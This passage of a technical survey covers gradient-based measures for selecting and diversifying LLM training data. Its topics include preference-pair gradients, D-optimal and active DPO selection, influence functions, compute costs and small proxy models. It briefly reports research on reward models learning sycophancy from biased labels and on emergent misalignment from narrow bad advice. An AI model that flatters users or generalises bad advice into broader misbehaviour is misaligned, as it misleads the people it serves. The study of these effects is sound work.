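Scoring every group by training on it takes a lot of compute, so Jiao and Xiong looked for a way to find the groups whose individual scores are most misleading with less compute. Their bound suggests using the spread of gradients within a group, which they call gradient diversity. They measure it by the mean pairwise cosine distance, which is one minus the mean cosine between pairs of gradients.

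For a group of n gradients scaled to length one, gradient diversity equals n/(n − 1) times the spread in the bound. *GIFT* (2026) describes an older measure with the same name, which divides the sum of the gradients' squared lengths by the squared length of their sum. When all gradients have length one and the groups are the same size, the two measures rank the groups identically.

Earlier tests of gradient diversity compared it with the benchmark results of models trained on different datasets. Here, training on each group starts from the same weights, and the outcome is the measured change in loss on a fixed reference set, so neither biased judges nor differences between training runs affect it. The aim is to predict the gap between a group's score and the average of its members' scores.

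Gradient diversity had a Spearman correlation of 0.58 to 0.63 with this gap in both settings and at every group size. The Vendi score of an external encoder's embeddings had a correlation of 0.48 at best, and a measure of how much better the texts compress together than separately had 0.57 at best. Both varied widely between settings. The share of distinct two- and three-token sequences had a moderate correlation in the reinforcement-learning data but was not a useful predictor in pre-training.

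Gradients do better in this comparison, but the two measures also use different formulas. The embedding measure uses the Vendi formula, while the gradient measure uses mean distance, which responds directly to the cancellation that causes the gap. Applying mean distance to the embeddings as well would show how much of the gradients' advantage comes from the formula.

A direction shared by most gradients can also affect the measure. *LESSER* reports a median cosine of 0.81 between the gradients of two random batches of 128 examples. Groups could therefore differ in gradient diversity partly because their gradients contain more or less of this shared direction.

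Jiao and Xiong then measured the true group score, by training, for only the 20% of groups with the highest gradient diversity, and used GradSim for the rest. The resulting ranking had 75% of the truly best tenth of groups in its own top tenth. This share was 44% when the 20% were chosen by embedding Vendi score, 40% when they were chosen by compression, and 20% when they were chosen at random. Over the whole pool, the ranking based on gradient diversity had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true ranking, so it was better at finding the top groups than at ordering the rest.

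The matched pool may make this task easier. Since the average individual scores are nearly equal, a group with a large gap has an unusually good or bad group score. If the reference loss mostly curves upward, as in the toy example, then in theory the most diverse groups will also have the best scores. In an ordinary pool, a diverse group could have a large gap and still be a poor choice because its examples are individually unhelpful.

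The saving in GPU use depends on sampling examples within each group. Jiao and Xiong measure GPU use as memory multiplied by the time it is in use. By that measure, the full diagnostic with a 20% budget uses 79% as much as scoring every group by training. Computing gradients for only a tenth of each group's examples lowers this to 26%, and the method still finds 69% of the best groups.

The full diagnostic saves memory but not computation. Computing every example's gradient takes about as many operations as training on every group once, so by the paper's operation counts, the full diagnostic takes about 1.19 times as many operations as scoring all the groups directly. With the 10% sample, it takes about 0.30 times as many.

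## Preference pairs in the space of the reward model or policy

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator marked as better, whereas the training data discussed so far consists of single texts that a model learns to predict. Developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the language model (the policy) to write responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs. Either way, the model learns from the difference between the two responses, so pairs about cooking and law can teach it the same thing.

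### The gradient of a preference pair

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Suppose the score of a response y is linear, w · φ(y), where φ(y) is the vector of hidden features the model computes for the prompt and response. Write Δ = φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻) for the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The model then gives the annotator's choice the probability

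p = σ(w · Δ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The loss is −log σ(w · Δ). The derivative of −log σ(t) is −(1 − σ(t)), so by the chain rule

∇ℓ = −(1 − p) Δ.

The gradient is the feature difference multiplied by 1 − p, the probability the model gives to the wrong order. A pair that the model already ranks with confidence has almost no gradient, and swapping the labels reverses the gradient's direction. For two pairs, the inner product is

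⟨∇ℓ, ∇ℓ′⟩ = (1 − p)(1 − p′)(Δ · Δ′).

For a linear reward model trained on preference pairs, gradients and feature differences give the same diversity score once both are scaled to length one. The prediction error for each pair is a positive number, so it cancels out of the cosine, whereas with instruction data it was a vector over the whole vocabulary and could make two gradients conflict even when the hidden states were identical. The two scores can differ if training also changes the layers that compute the features.

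DPO uses β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the score, where π is the policy's probability for the response, π₀ is that of a fixed reference model and β is a constant. The reference model doesn't change during training, so the gradient is

∇ℓ = −β(1 − p) [∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)].

This is a scaled difference between two gradients of the kind used for instruction data.

### Two topics and one lesson

Suppose a reward model has one feature for length, one for accuracy, and several for topic. Both responses in a pair share a topic, so the topic features cancel when one response's features are subtracted from the other's.

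| Pair | Topic | The chosen response is | Feature difference (length, accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cooking | longer | (0.8, 0) |
| B | Law | longer | (0.5, 0) |
| C | Cooking | more accurate | (0, 0.6) |

An external encoder that mainly captures topic would treat A and C as duplicates and B as different. In the reward model's space, A and B are the duplicates, because both teach that longer is better. The Vendi score is about 1.89 in both spaces, even though the duplicates differ. A curator who uses the encoder and can keep only two pairs might keep A and B, in which case the reward model would learn nothing about accuracy.

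### Why preference datasets look so diverse

Wang and colleagues also computed log determinant distance (LDD) for four preference datasets: OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, SHP, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used the same model and sample size as for the instruction data. The loss was the log odds of the preferred response over the worse one, so each vector was the difference between the two responses' gradients.

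Preference datasets were much more diverse than instruction datasets by this measure. For some, the examples added late in the greedy selection contributed about as much diversity as the early ones. UltraFeedback scored as more diverse than the instruction data even though it takes its prompts from FLAN, UltraChat and other existing sources. Wang and colleagues call the result surprising and leave the explanation to later work. They didn't train any models on the preference data, so the result doesn't show that a lower LDD leads to a better reward model or policy.

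The change of loss could produce much of this gap. Subtracting the rejected response's gradient from the chosen response's gradient removes whatever the two have in common, such as the prompt's effect or a direction shared by nearly all gradients. As in the DeGMatch example, the gradients of two chosen responses can have a cosine of 0.9 only because they share a large component. If the gradients of the rejected responses consist of that component alone, subtracting them lowers the LDD from 0.55 to 0. Recomputing LDD on the chosen responses alone, with the ordinary instruction loss, would show how much of the gap remains.

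Small margins could have a similar effect. When the two responses are almost equally good, their gradient difference mostly reflects incidental wording rather than quality, and scaling it to length one amplifies the incidental part. Suppose each difference combines a shared quality direction with independent noise of length 1. If the shared part has length 3, two pairs have a cosine of 0.9 and an LDD of 0.55. If it has length 0.5, the cosine is 0.2 and the LDD is about 0.01. A dataset of pairs with small margins would therefore look almost as varied as random vectors.

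Noisy labels are a less likely explanation. A wrong label reverses a gradient, and LDD's kernel places opposite gradients farthest apart. With two pairs, reversing one label changes a cosine of 0.9 between their gradients to −0.9 and lowers the LDD from 0.55 to about −0.01. But in a dataset of 50,000 pairs, wrong labels would split a crowded group of similar gradients into two opposite groups that are still crowded, so the effect should be much smaller.

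### Choosing pairs before anyone has labelled them

Human comparisons are expensive, so several research groups have tried to choose the pairs that are most worth labelling. They can't compute the gradients directly, because the direction of the gradient depends on the missing label. They can, however, average over the two possible labels. If the model is right about the probabilities, the gradient is −(1 − p)Δ with probability p and pΔ with probability 1 − p. The average of its outer product with itself is

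p(1 − p) ΔΔᵀ.

The sum of this quantity over the chosen pairs is the Fisher information. D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics, chooses the pairs that maximise its determinant. This favours pairs whose feature differences point in new directions, as a determinantal point process (DPP) on gradients does. The factor p(1 − p) also favours pairs whose outcome the model can't predict, since it is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

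In the example above, an untrained reward model gives the correct ranking of every pair a probability of 0.5. The determinant is 0 for A and B, 0.0144 for A and C, and 0.0056 for B and C, so the method selects A and C. Suppose the model then learns a weight of 5 on length. The probability of the correct ranking rises to 0.98 for A and 0.92 for B, and the determinants become 0.0010 for A and C and 0.0016 for B and C. The method now selects B instead of A because the model is less certain about B.

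Because of the factor p(1 − p), D-optimal design can also be less likely to select mislabelled pairs than a method that picks the longest gradients. If a trained model gives an incorrect label in an existing dataset a probability of 0.1, the pair's gradient has a factor of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a pair the model is unsure about, so selecting the longest gradients would favour the mislabelled pair. The mislabelled pair's information factor is only 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the uncertain pair, so D-optimal design would tend to avoid it.

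Variants differ in what they select and when. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) chooses all the pairs before collecting any labels, while *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) chooses the annotators as well as the conversations.

### Tests on reward models

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, applied D-optimal design to the last hidden layer of a reward model, a small network that took embeddings from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B or Llama 3 8B as input. In each round, the team drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, giving 22,500 possible comparisons. Each method chose between 125 and 1,000 of these for labelling, and the team retrained the reward model afterwards. Existing reward models provided the labels in place of human annotators.

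The paper compared eight methods on Anthropic's datasets of helpful and harmless conversations, with five runs each. The measures included how well the new reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top-ranked response was. D-optimal design and a variant that also counts earlier labels did best and gave the most stable results.

The comparison included two methods that each use only part of the criterion. One selected for diversity alone by maximising the determinant of the feature differences without the factor p(1 − p). The other selected for uncertainty alone by taking the pairs with probabilities closest to 0.5. Both did worse than D-optimal design, which suggests that diversity in the reward model's space helps but isn't enough by itself.

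The algorithm doesn't fully enforce diversity, though. Finding the exact best set of pairs is too hard, so Shen and colleagues estimate how much each pair contributes to the determinant of the whole pool and take the pairs with the highest estimates. Two nearly identical pairs get nearly the same estimate, so the method can select both. Smaller batches worked better, which is consistent with this weakness but could also result from retraining the model more often.

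Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts made all the methods more efficient. The topic doesn't cancel when the features of two such responses are subtracted, so the differences may cover more directions. The study used the same language-model embeddings for every method and didn't test an external encoder, so its results support the selection rule but don't show which model's space is best.

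### Tests on policies

In *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025) apply the same criterion to DPO, using features from the policy's last hidden layer. Their method ADPO collects labels one at a time, while ADPO+ selects from pairs that already have labels. They prove that the largest error in the model's log odds for any pair shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of selected pairs. The proof assumes that the log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to normalisation, which isn't true when all of a language model's layers are trained.

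In a simulation that met this assumption, with preferences built from image features, ADPO+ needed fewer than 8,192 pairs to match the lowest maximum error that random selection reached with 32,768. This reduces the training needed but not the labelling, because ADPO+ first fits a model to all the labels. ADPO, which starts with no labels, came second on this measure.

The results on language models were less clear. Kveton and colleagues trained a Llama 3.2 model with three billion weights and a Phi-3 model on subsets drawn from 5,000 pairs in Nectar, a preference dataset. ADPO+ clearly produced the widest margins between preferred and rejected responses, but no method was clearly best at ranking the preferred response higher, which the researchers think is because many responses were of similar quality. The subsets contained about 2,000 to 4,000 of the 5,000 pairs, so the larger ones had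 to overlap heavily. By the paper's formulas, the measures are also computed on all 5,000 pairs, including those used for training.

Both of these methods use only the last layer. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, instead use gradients from an adapter in the policy, which they scale to length one and project to 8,192 numbers. For each candidate they take d, the difference between the gradients of the two responses' scores, and choose the pair with the largest

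√(dᵀ V⁻¹ d),

where V is the sum of ddᵀ over the pairs already chosen. Adding a pair multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + dᵀV⁻¹d, so this is a greedy search for the largest determinant, without the factor p(1 − p). ActiveDPO updates V after every choice, which makes near-duplicates less attractive.

The ActiveDPO experiments used Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen3 4B, with summaries of Reddit posts and long-form answers to questions. In each round, the current policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the method chose 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. ActiveDPO generally led to higher rewards than random selection and two earlier methods, although in one setting all the methods achieved similar rewards. The same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the final policies. The results therefore show that the policy learned that reward model's preferences with fewer labels,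 but not that people would prefer its answers.

Scaling the gradients to unit norm helped on the long-form answers but made little difference on the summaries. The paper gives contradictory reasons for the scaling, stating in one place that longer responses have smaller gradients and in another that they have larger ones. Larger gradients seem more likely here, because DPO sums the tokens' log-probabilities, whereas the instruction loss averages them.

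Such methods may help less with newer models. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Random Is Hard to Beat* that random selection is a surprisingly strong baseline for DPO when the current policy generates the candidate responses, which they attribute to how rich those responses already are. Selecting by determinant can only improve on random selection if random pairs are fairly redundant, as Wang and colleagues found when they selected instruction data from UltraChat.

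### Influence functions on human feedback

Influence functions also use the gradients of preference pairs, but they retain the sign that D-optimal design ignores. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used them to find biased labels. For a labelled pair with loss ℓ, they compute

influence = −∇L_valᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ,

where L_val is the loss on a small validation set and H is the Hessian of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would raise the validation loss. If the validation set consists of pairs in which the better response is also the shorter one, a pair that rewards length will tend to have a gradient in the opposite direction and a positive influence.

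They trained Llama 3 8B as a reward model on 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's dataset. In one version they changed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses, and in another they changed 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones, which flatter or simply agree with the user. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a changed pair gets a higher score than an unchanged one. Influence reached an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

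Distances between the reward model's own activations reached only about 0.6, even though the team picked the layer where these distances worked best. This directly compares gradients and hidden states in one reward model, but the formulas differ too. The distances measured how far a pair was from the validation pairs, using the chosen and rejected activations side by side, while influence measures whether two gradients agree or conflict. Subtracting the rejected activations from the chosen ones and taking inner products would test the hidden states more fairly.

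The method also found labelling errors that were already in the original dataset. Human reviewers checked the 100 pairs that most increased the loss on concise answers and judged 47 to be mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 ties. By comparison, they judged 13 of 100 random pairs to be mislabelled. A validation set that favours short answers will also flag pairs in which the longer answer is better. Fifty validation pairs were enough to detect length bias, but taking them from a different dataset lowered the AUC to 0.62.

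The 13% rate is also relevant to the LDD result, since HH-RLHF is the same Anthropic dataset. If that share of the labels is wrong, most pairs in a crowded direction still point the same way, so label noise can explain little of the dataset's apparent diversity.

### Which space to compare pairs in

The best evidence that preference data should suit a particular model comes from an experiment by Lin and colleagues. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B on two separate parts of an instruction dataset, then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. One of the three gave the highest win rate for the second version and the lowest for the first. An external encoder gives those datasets the same vectors whichever version trains on them, so those vectors alone couldn't have predicted the reversal. But Lin and colleagues didn't check whether gradients would have predicted it, and the result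 rests on only six trained models.

None of these studies compares a reward model's features, a policy's gradients and an external encoder on the same pairs. The closest is the comparison between ActiveDPO and APO, an earlier method that uses features from a separate reward model. The version of APO that Lin and colleagues ran didn't generate new responses as the policy improved, so the gap between the two methods could be due to the responses rather than the features.

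A fair comparison would use the same candidates and selection rule for all three spaces. With the external encoder, it would also subtract the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's. In the cooking and law example, the encoder failed because it embedded the topic, and subtraction would remove most of the topic information. If the encoder still did worse, the remaining gap would be better evidence for using the reward model or policy.

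## Computing cost, and whether a small proxy model can stand in for a large one

Gradient measures need a forward and a backward pass through a model for every candidate example, including the ones the curator will discard. If the curator uses the target model, the one to be fine-tuned, scoring a pool can take as much computation as training on it. Many studies therefore compute the gradients with a proxy model, a smaller or different model. This saves computation, but the measure no longer comes from the model being trained.

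### The cost of a million examples

A forward pass takes about 2 operations per weight for every token, one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass takes about twice as many, so computing a gradient, which requires both passes, takes about 6. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) counts the operations for Llama 2 models in more detail and gets totals 12% to 20% higher, so the simple rule is good enough for rough estimates.

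Suppose a pool has one million examples of 500 tokens each.

| Computation | Operations per weight per token | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch of training, 7B target | 6 | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Gradients, 7B target | 6 | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Hidden states, 7B target | 2 | 7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Embeddings, 7B external encoder | 2 | 7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Gradients, 0.5B proxy | 6 | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Embeddings, 0.22B external encoder | 2 | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ |

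Collecting the target model's own gradients once takes about as much compute as training it for one pass over the whole pool. LESS collects them at four checkpoints. Collecting gradients from a proxy with half a billion weights takes a fourteenth as much compute as collecting them from the target, and about a fifth as much as running the 7B encoder. In the main G-Vendi study, gradients therefore took less compute than the encoder's embeddings, and they also predicted better. A small encoder takes about a seventh as much compute as the proxy's gradients.

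In practice, the computation can be more or less demanding. With LoRA, the backward pass skips the gradients of the frozen weights, which lowers the count to about 4 operations. But a diversity measure needs each example's gradient separately, and GPUs usually compute these less efficiently than the summed batch gradient used in ordinary training.

### Storing and shortening the gradients

At four bytes per number, one gradient from a 0.5B model takes up 2 gigabytes, and a million take up 2 petabytes. Randomly projecting each gradient to 1,024 numbers reduces the total to about 4 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. For the 8,192-number gradients in LESS, Yin and Rush list 17.7 gigabytes, which works out to two bytes per number.

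Projecting a gradient of half a billion entries with a dense 1,024-row matrix takes about 10¹² operations, compared with 1.5 × 10¹² to compute the gradient for a 500-token example. The projection therefore adds about two thirds to the computation, whatever the size of the model. With 8,192 rows, it would take more than five times as many operations as computing the gradient. LESS avoids most of this computation by projecting the gradient of a LoRA adapter, which is much shorter than the full gradient.

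Several libraries and methods reduce the overhead. *GraSS* (2025) uses a projection matrix made mostly of zeros and also exploits the many zeros in the gradients. *dattri-LLM* (2026) can use random matrices to shorten a layer's inputs and error vectors before multiplying them together, so it never has to build the full gradient. It must use the same matrices for every gradient it will compare, even across machines.

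*LoRIF* (2026) reduces storage further. If a layer's projected gradient is a 32-by-32 table, the method can store just one column and one row whose product approximates the table, which takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. Attribution remained useful even at this setting, the most aggressive one.

### How the cost grows with the dataset

Doubling the number of examples doubles the computation needed for the gradients. For a measure that compares every pair, it also quadruples the number of comparisons. G-Vendi avoids these pairwise comparisons by using the covariance matrix instead of the kernel matrix. For the million-example pool, building the covariance matrix takes about 2 × 10¹² operations, which is negligible compared with computing the gradients. The kernel matrix would fill 4 terabytes, and finding its eigenvalues would take on the order of 10¹⁸ operations, nearly as many as computing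 the proxy's gradients.

Average pairwise cosine similarity can be computed in one pass through the data, because it follows from the length of the average normalized vector. Jung and colleagues say that average pairwise similarity is less efficient than their score because it needs the full table of similarities, but cosines don't require that table. NovelSum does need the individual distances, because it ranks each example's neighbours.

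### When gradient selection repays its cost

A curator who selects data to save computation has to count the selection as well as the training. Suppose a model with s weights scores the whole pool once, and a target with N weights then trains for one pass on a fraction f of it. Compared with training on everything, the total cost is

s/N + f.

If the target model scores the data itself and keeps 5%, scoring and training together take 5% more compute than training on the full pool. If the scoring model is a tenth of the target's size, they take 15% as much compute as training on the full pool, so the fair comparison is with training the target on a random 15% of the pool.

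Yin and Rush made this kind of comparison with more than 600 training runs. They selected between 2.5% and 100% of a pool of 95.7 million tokens and tested the trained models on knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The selection methods included LESS, perplexity, a small external encoder and BM25, a search formula that matches texts by the words they share. By their estimates, BM25 takes 10⁸ operations on this pool, the encoder 4.4 × 10¹⁶, perplexity 1.5 × 10¹⁸ and LESS 8.3 × 10¹⁸. Training Llama 2 7B for one epoch takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations.

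LESS was consistently the best method when the amount of training data was held equal, but BM25 and the encoder did better on the 7B and 13B models when total computation was held equal. LESS and perplexity became worthwhile only for Llama 2 70B, when a 7B model scored the data and the subset was larger than 5% of the tokens. Results for Llama 3 8B were nearly identical to those for Llama 2 7B.

Yin and Rush estimate, from curves fitted to the 7B and 13B results, that the trained model should be about 5 times as large as the selecting model when selecting by perplexity and about 10 times as large when selecting by gradients. The 70B runs support the second figure, since 70 is ten times 7. But there were no runs at ratios between about 2 and 10, so the threshold for gradients could be well below 10. The compute estimate for LESS could also be too low, because it comes partly from running times.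 Counting four gradients per example at the full rate gives an estimate more than twice as high.

Reusing the gradients for several target tasks reduces the compute needed per task. For Llama 2 7B on the knowledge test, LESS matched the best low-compute methods once the curator had 10 target tasks for the same pool, and beat them with 20. A diversity score needs no target examples, so a curator can compute it once and use it for every model trained on that pool.

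Two assumptions make the comparison less favorable to gradient-based selection than it might be in practice. Training made only one pass over the selected data, as Yin and Rush acknowledge. If the scoring model is a tenth of the target's size and 5% of the pool is selected, a random subset that uses the same total compute is 15% of the pool with one pass of training, but only 7.5% with four. Their fitted curves also assume that every method reaches the same best performance after one epoch. But LESS's selections sometimes beat the full dataset, and a curator who wants the best model may accept using more compute for that.

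### Changing the proxy in G-Vendi

A proxy with half a billion weights easily meets the ratio of 10 for a 7B target. To check whether the choice of proxy matters, Jung and colleagues recomputed G-Vendi with two other models on their mathematics subsets of 10,000 examples. They trained the base version of Llama-3.2-1B on these subsets. The table gives rank correlations.

| Proxy | With the original G-Vendi | With performance on unseen benchmarks |
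|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct (original) | 1 | 0.898 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.899 | 0.909 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (base model) | 0.811 | 0.772 |

Jung and colleagues suggest that the Llama proxy did slightly better because it shares a base model with the trained model. But the difference of 0.011 is much smaller than the likely uncertainty in either correlation.

Whether a proxy is instruction-tuned seems to matter more than its model family. The two instruction-tuned proxies come from different companies and one is twice the size of the other, yet their measurements agree more closely than those of the original Qwen proxy and its own base model. The base model's measurements also correlate much less with performance.

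The ablation omits the most relevant proxy, the trained model itself. The trained model was a base model, and the base version of Qwen was a worse proxy than the tuned version, so the trained model's own gradients might predict its results less well than gradients from an unrelated tuned model. That would weaken the idea that diversity should depend on the model being trained, and testing it would take little compute.

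Jung and colleagues also kept the proxy fixed and changed the trained model, training three different models on each of five subsets of 10,000 examples. Subsets with higher G-Vendi led to better results across model sizes and families, and for Llama-3.1-8B the accuracy varied by up to 25.4% between subsets. But five subsets are very few, and the fifteen training runs aren't independent tests, because a subset with poor solutions would hurt all three models. The result shows that the same subsets work well for different models, but it gives less evidence that G-Vendi explains why.

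### Compressing the target into a proxy

Ready-made small models come in only a few sizes, and their gradients may not resemble the target model's. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a proxy, called Iprox, from the target model.

The first stage compresses each weight matrix W into the product of two thin matrices. The usual way to do this is singular value decomposition, which keeps the parts of W that contribute most to its size. In a small test network, this preserved the loss fairly well but quickly lost the ranking of examples by influence. Iprox therefore weights the compression by how much each part affects the data. If compression changes W by E, the loss on an example changes by about

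δᵀ E h,

where h is the layer's input and δ is its error vector. Iprox chooses the compressed matrix that keeps the average square of this quantity small.

Suppose a layer has two separate weights, 3 and 1, and the proxy can keep only one. Ordinary compression keeps the 3. If the first weight's input is usually about 0.1 and the second's is about 1, with equal errors, their typical contributions are 0.3 and 1, so Iprox would keep the second weight.

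Chen and colleagues prove that keeping this quantity small limits the change in influence. However, the proof assumes that compression never changes a layer's output in a direction close to perpendicular to the error vector. In layers with thousands of outputs, unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the proof gives limited assurance and the experiments matter more.

The second stage trains the compressed proxy to imitate the target's gradients. The two models have weight matrices of different shapes, so Iprox first projects the target's gradients onto the proxy's thin matrices. An extra loss term keeps the proxy's predicted probabilities close to the target's. The two stages together use 1% of the pool.

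To test the proxies, Chen and colleagues selected 5% of Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions, using a simplified form of TracIn. They then fine-tuned the target model on the selection. The table gives average scores over MMLU, BBH and TydiQA.

| Target | Target's own gradients | Ready-made small model | Smallest Iprox in the main test | Largest Iprox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.05 | 47.35 (1B) | 47.54 (1.3B) | 48.97 (2.5B) |
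| Gemma 3 4B | 45.16 | 44.12 (1B) | 45.65 (1.6B) | 47.06 (3B) |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.69 | 63.81 (1.7B) | 64.18 (1.5B) | 65.32 (3.1B) |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.22 | 59.06 (1.5B) | 60.43 (3.3B) | 61.62 (5.8B) |

Selecting with a ready-made small model instead of the target lowered scores by 0.9 to 2.2 points. Iprox did better than the ready-made model in every row of the table, but its proxies were usually larger. An Iprox proxy was smaller than the ready-made one only for Qwen3, where it led by 0.37 points. The table has no error bars, and it doesn't include random selection, so it can't show how much of the benefit of selecting data each proxy keeps.

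For three of the four targets, the largest Iprox also selected better data than the target did. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign that smaller models can find data that generalises better. But Iprox is meant to copy the target's influence scores, and a perfect copy would select exactly the same data. Either the lead is due to chance or the target's own scores aren't the best way to identify the data that will improve it.

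The weighting in the first stage is important. With ordinary compression instead, the average for Llama fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points, below the ready-made 1B model at every size tested. Compressing too far also put Iprox below the ready-made model on Llama, with a score of 46.67 when 90% of the compressible weights were removed.

Chen and colleagues also measured the diversity of the subsets, using the average distance from each selected example to its nearest neighbour. For all three Llama tasks, this distance was lower with the ready-made 1B model than with Iprox. A small proxy may therefore choose more repetitive data, although the selection rule did not discourage repetition.

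In the paper's timings on Llama, influence scoring took about 90 minutes with the 3B target and 43 to 51 minutes with Iprox, including the time to build the proxy. That is a saving of 43% to 52%, though the paper describes it as more than half. The ready-made 1B model took about 40 minutes.

### Loss curves from a model with 70 million weights

A proxy can also avoid the need for per-example gradients. *SmallToLarge (S2L)* (Yang, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) trains a small model and records its loss on every example at intervals, which gives each example a loss curve. It then groups the curves into 100 clusters and selects equal numbers of examples from each where it can, so rare kinds of example make up a larger share of the selection than of the pool.

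This takes much less compute than collecting gradients from a large model. For the million-example pool, training a model with 70 million weights for three epochs takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, and computing each set of losses takes another 7 × 10¹⁶.

The justification is a theorem that examples with similar loss curves on the proxy have similar gradients on the target. The theorem assumes that transfer succeeds, because it requires each example's loss curve on the target to resemble its curve on the proxy. Its bound on the difference between the gradients also includes a term that remains even if two curves are identical. An algebra problem and a translation could have the same loss curve just because the model learns both at the same speed.

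The experiments used MathInstruct and models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers selected 50,000 examples with Pythia-70M and trained Phi-2 on them for as many steps as training on the full dataset would take. Phi-2 averaged 57.3 over six benchmarks, compared with 54.1 when trained on random examples, 54.5 on examples selected from hidden states by facility location, and 57.7 on the full dataset. Two other small models worked about equally well as proxies for Pythia-410M.

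The claim that the method works with a proxy 100 times smaller than the target has less support. It rests on results for Llama 2 7B, which averaged 48.2 with half the data and 50.4 with all of it. There was no comparison with a randomly chosen half.

Balanced sampling could also explain part of the gain. S2L clusters each source in MathInstruct separately and then samples evenly from the clusters, which favours small sources. In the CoLM experiments on the same dataset, keeping the small sources improved accuracy by more than gradient matching did. Repeating S2L's procedure with embeddings instead of loss curves would show how much the loss curves add.

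### Agreement on datasets and agreement on examples

A proxy can rank two datasets in the same order as the large model even if the two models' scores differ for most of the individual examples. Suppose a proxy estimates each example's influence with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 1, and two datasets of 10,000 examples differ by 0.1 in average influence. The errors nearly cancel in the averages, so the difference is about seven times the standard deviation of the remaining error, and the proxy will almost always rank the datasets correctly. For two single examples that differ by 0.1, it will rank them correctly only about 53% of the time. This cancellation depends on the errors being independent. A proxy that underestimates the influence of every Bengali example would also underestimate the average for a Bengali dataset of any size.

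Two models can also give a set the same Vendi score but differ in which examples they treat as duplicates, as in the cooking and law example.

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) measured both kinds of agreement in pretraining. They trained models of several sizes on each of ten datasets and compared their losses on six test sets. The datasets generally ranked in much the same order with 57-million-weight models as with 760-million-weight models, though the smaller models used 175 times less computation. The agreement held even on some tasks where the small models did no better than guessing. It was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests, for models with 40 million weights, which used 370 times less computation.

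The small and large models responded similarly to changes in the training data on most individual HellaSwag questions, but less so on SQuAD questions. This comparison covers test questions, so it doesn't directly show whether the two models give similar results for individual training examples.

Selecting data is a more direct test of whether a small proxy can stand in for a large model. Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies of different sizes to choose pretraining data for the 760-million-weight model. Every proxy did much better than random selection, but performance began to fall when the proxy used only a quarter of the target's computation. Rankings of ten very different datasets stayed reliable across a 175-fold gap, so selection appears to need a proxy much closer to the target than ranking does.

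An image-classification test checked whether estimates of each training example's influence could predict the results of retraining on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.21 using the large model's own estimates and 0.19 using estimates from models 1,000 times smaller. The small models' estimates were nearly as accurate as the large model's, but the large model's estimates were themselves poor.

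Small models don't always rank even whole datasets the way large models do. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found correlations below 0.75 between the dataset rankings of small and large pretrained models at standard learning rates. Training the small models with much lower learning rates raised the correlations above 0.92. For fine-tuning, *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between the rankings of selected subsets on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights.

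Recent studies of individual examples give mixed results. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad advice makes it misbehave more widely. It compares the effects of removing the most and the least influential 20% of the examples. One model's rankings worked on others, including models from other families, but the target's own ranking generally worked best. Transfer between two models could be stronger in one direction than the other, and larger source models weren't consistently better. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) reports a less favourable result, in which Mistral 7B scored 39.7% on GSM8K after training on data selected with Qwen3 4B's gradients, compared with 42.7% after training on random data. The gap comes from one selection and is small enough to be chance, but it contrasts with the gain Mistral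 made from Llama's selection in the TAGCOS study.

The correlation of 0.899 between proxies' G-Vendi scores is for whole datasets, so it supports using a small proxy to choose between two versions of a synthetic dataset. Prismatic Synthesis needs a proxy that is also reliable for individual problems, because it accepts or rejects each new problem according to where the problem's gradient falls. Jung and colleagues didn't test whether another proxy would accept the same problems.

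### What a successful proxy implies

If a small Qwen model's gradients predict how well a Llama model will learn from a dataset, the useful information can't be specific to Llama. The two models have different weights, training data and tokenizers, but both have probably learned roughly which problems need the same method and which answers are hard to predict. Any competent language model may learn this.

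This changes the case for gradients, because a proxy is a separate model that turns each example into a vector, which is in practice what an external encoder does. The proxy's advantage could come from how the vector is made, since a gradient also reflects the model's errors on the response. If so, gradients would be a better general-purpose representation of training data, and a curator could publish one set of projected gradients for others to reuse.

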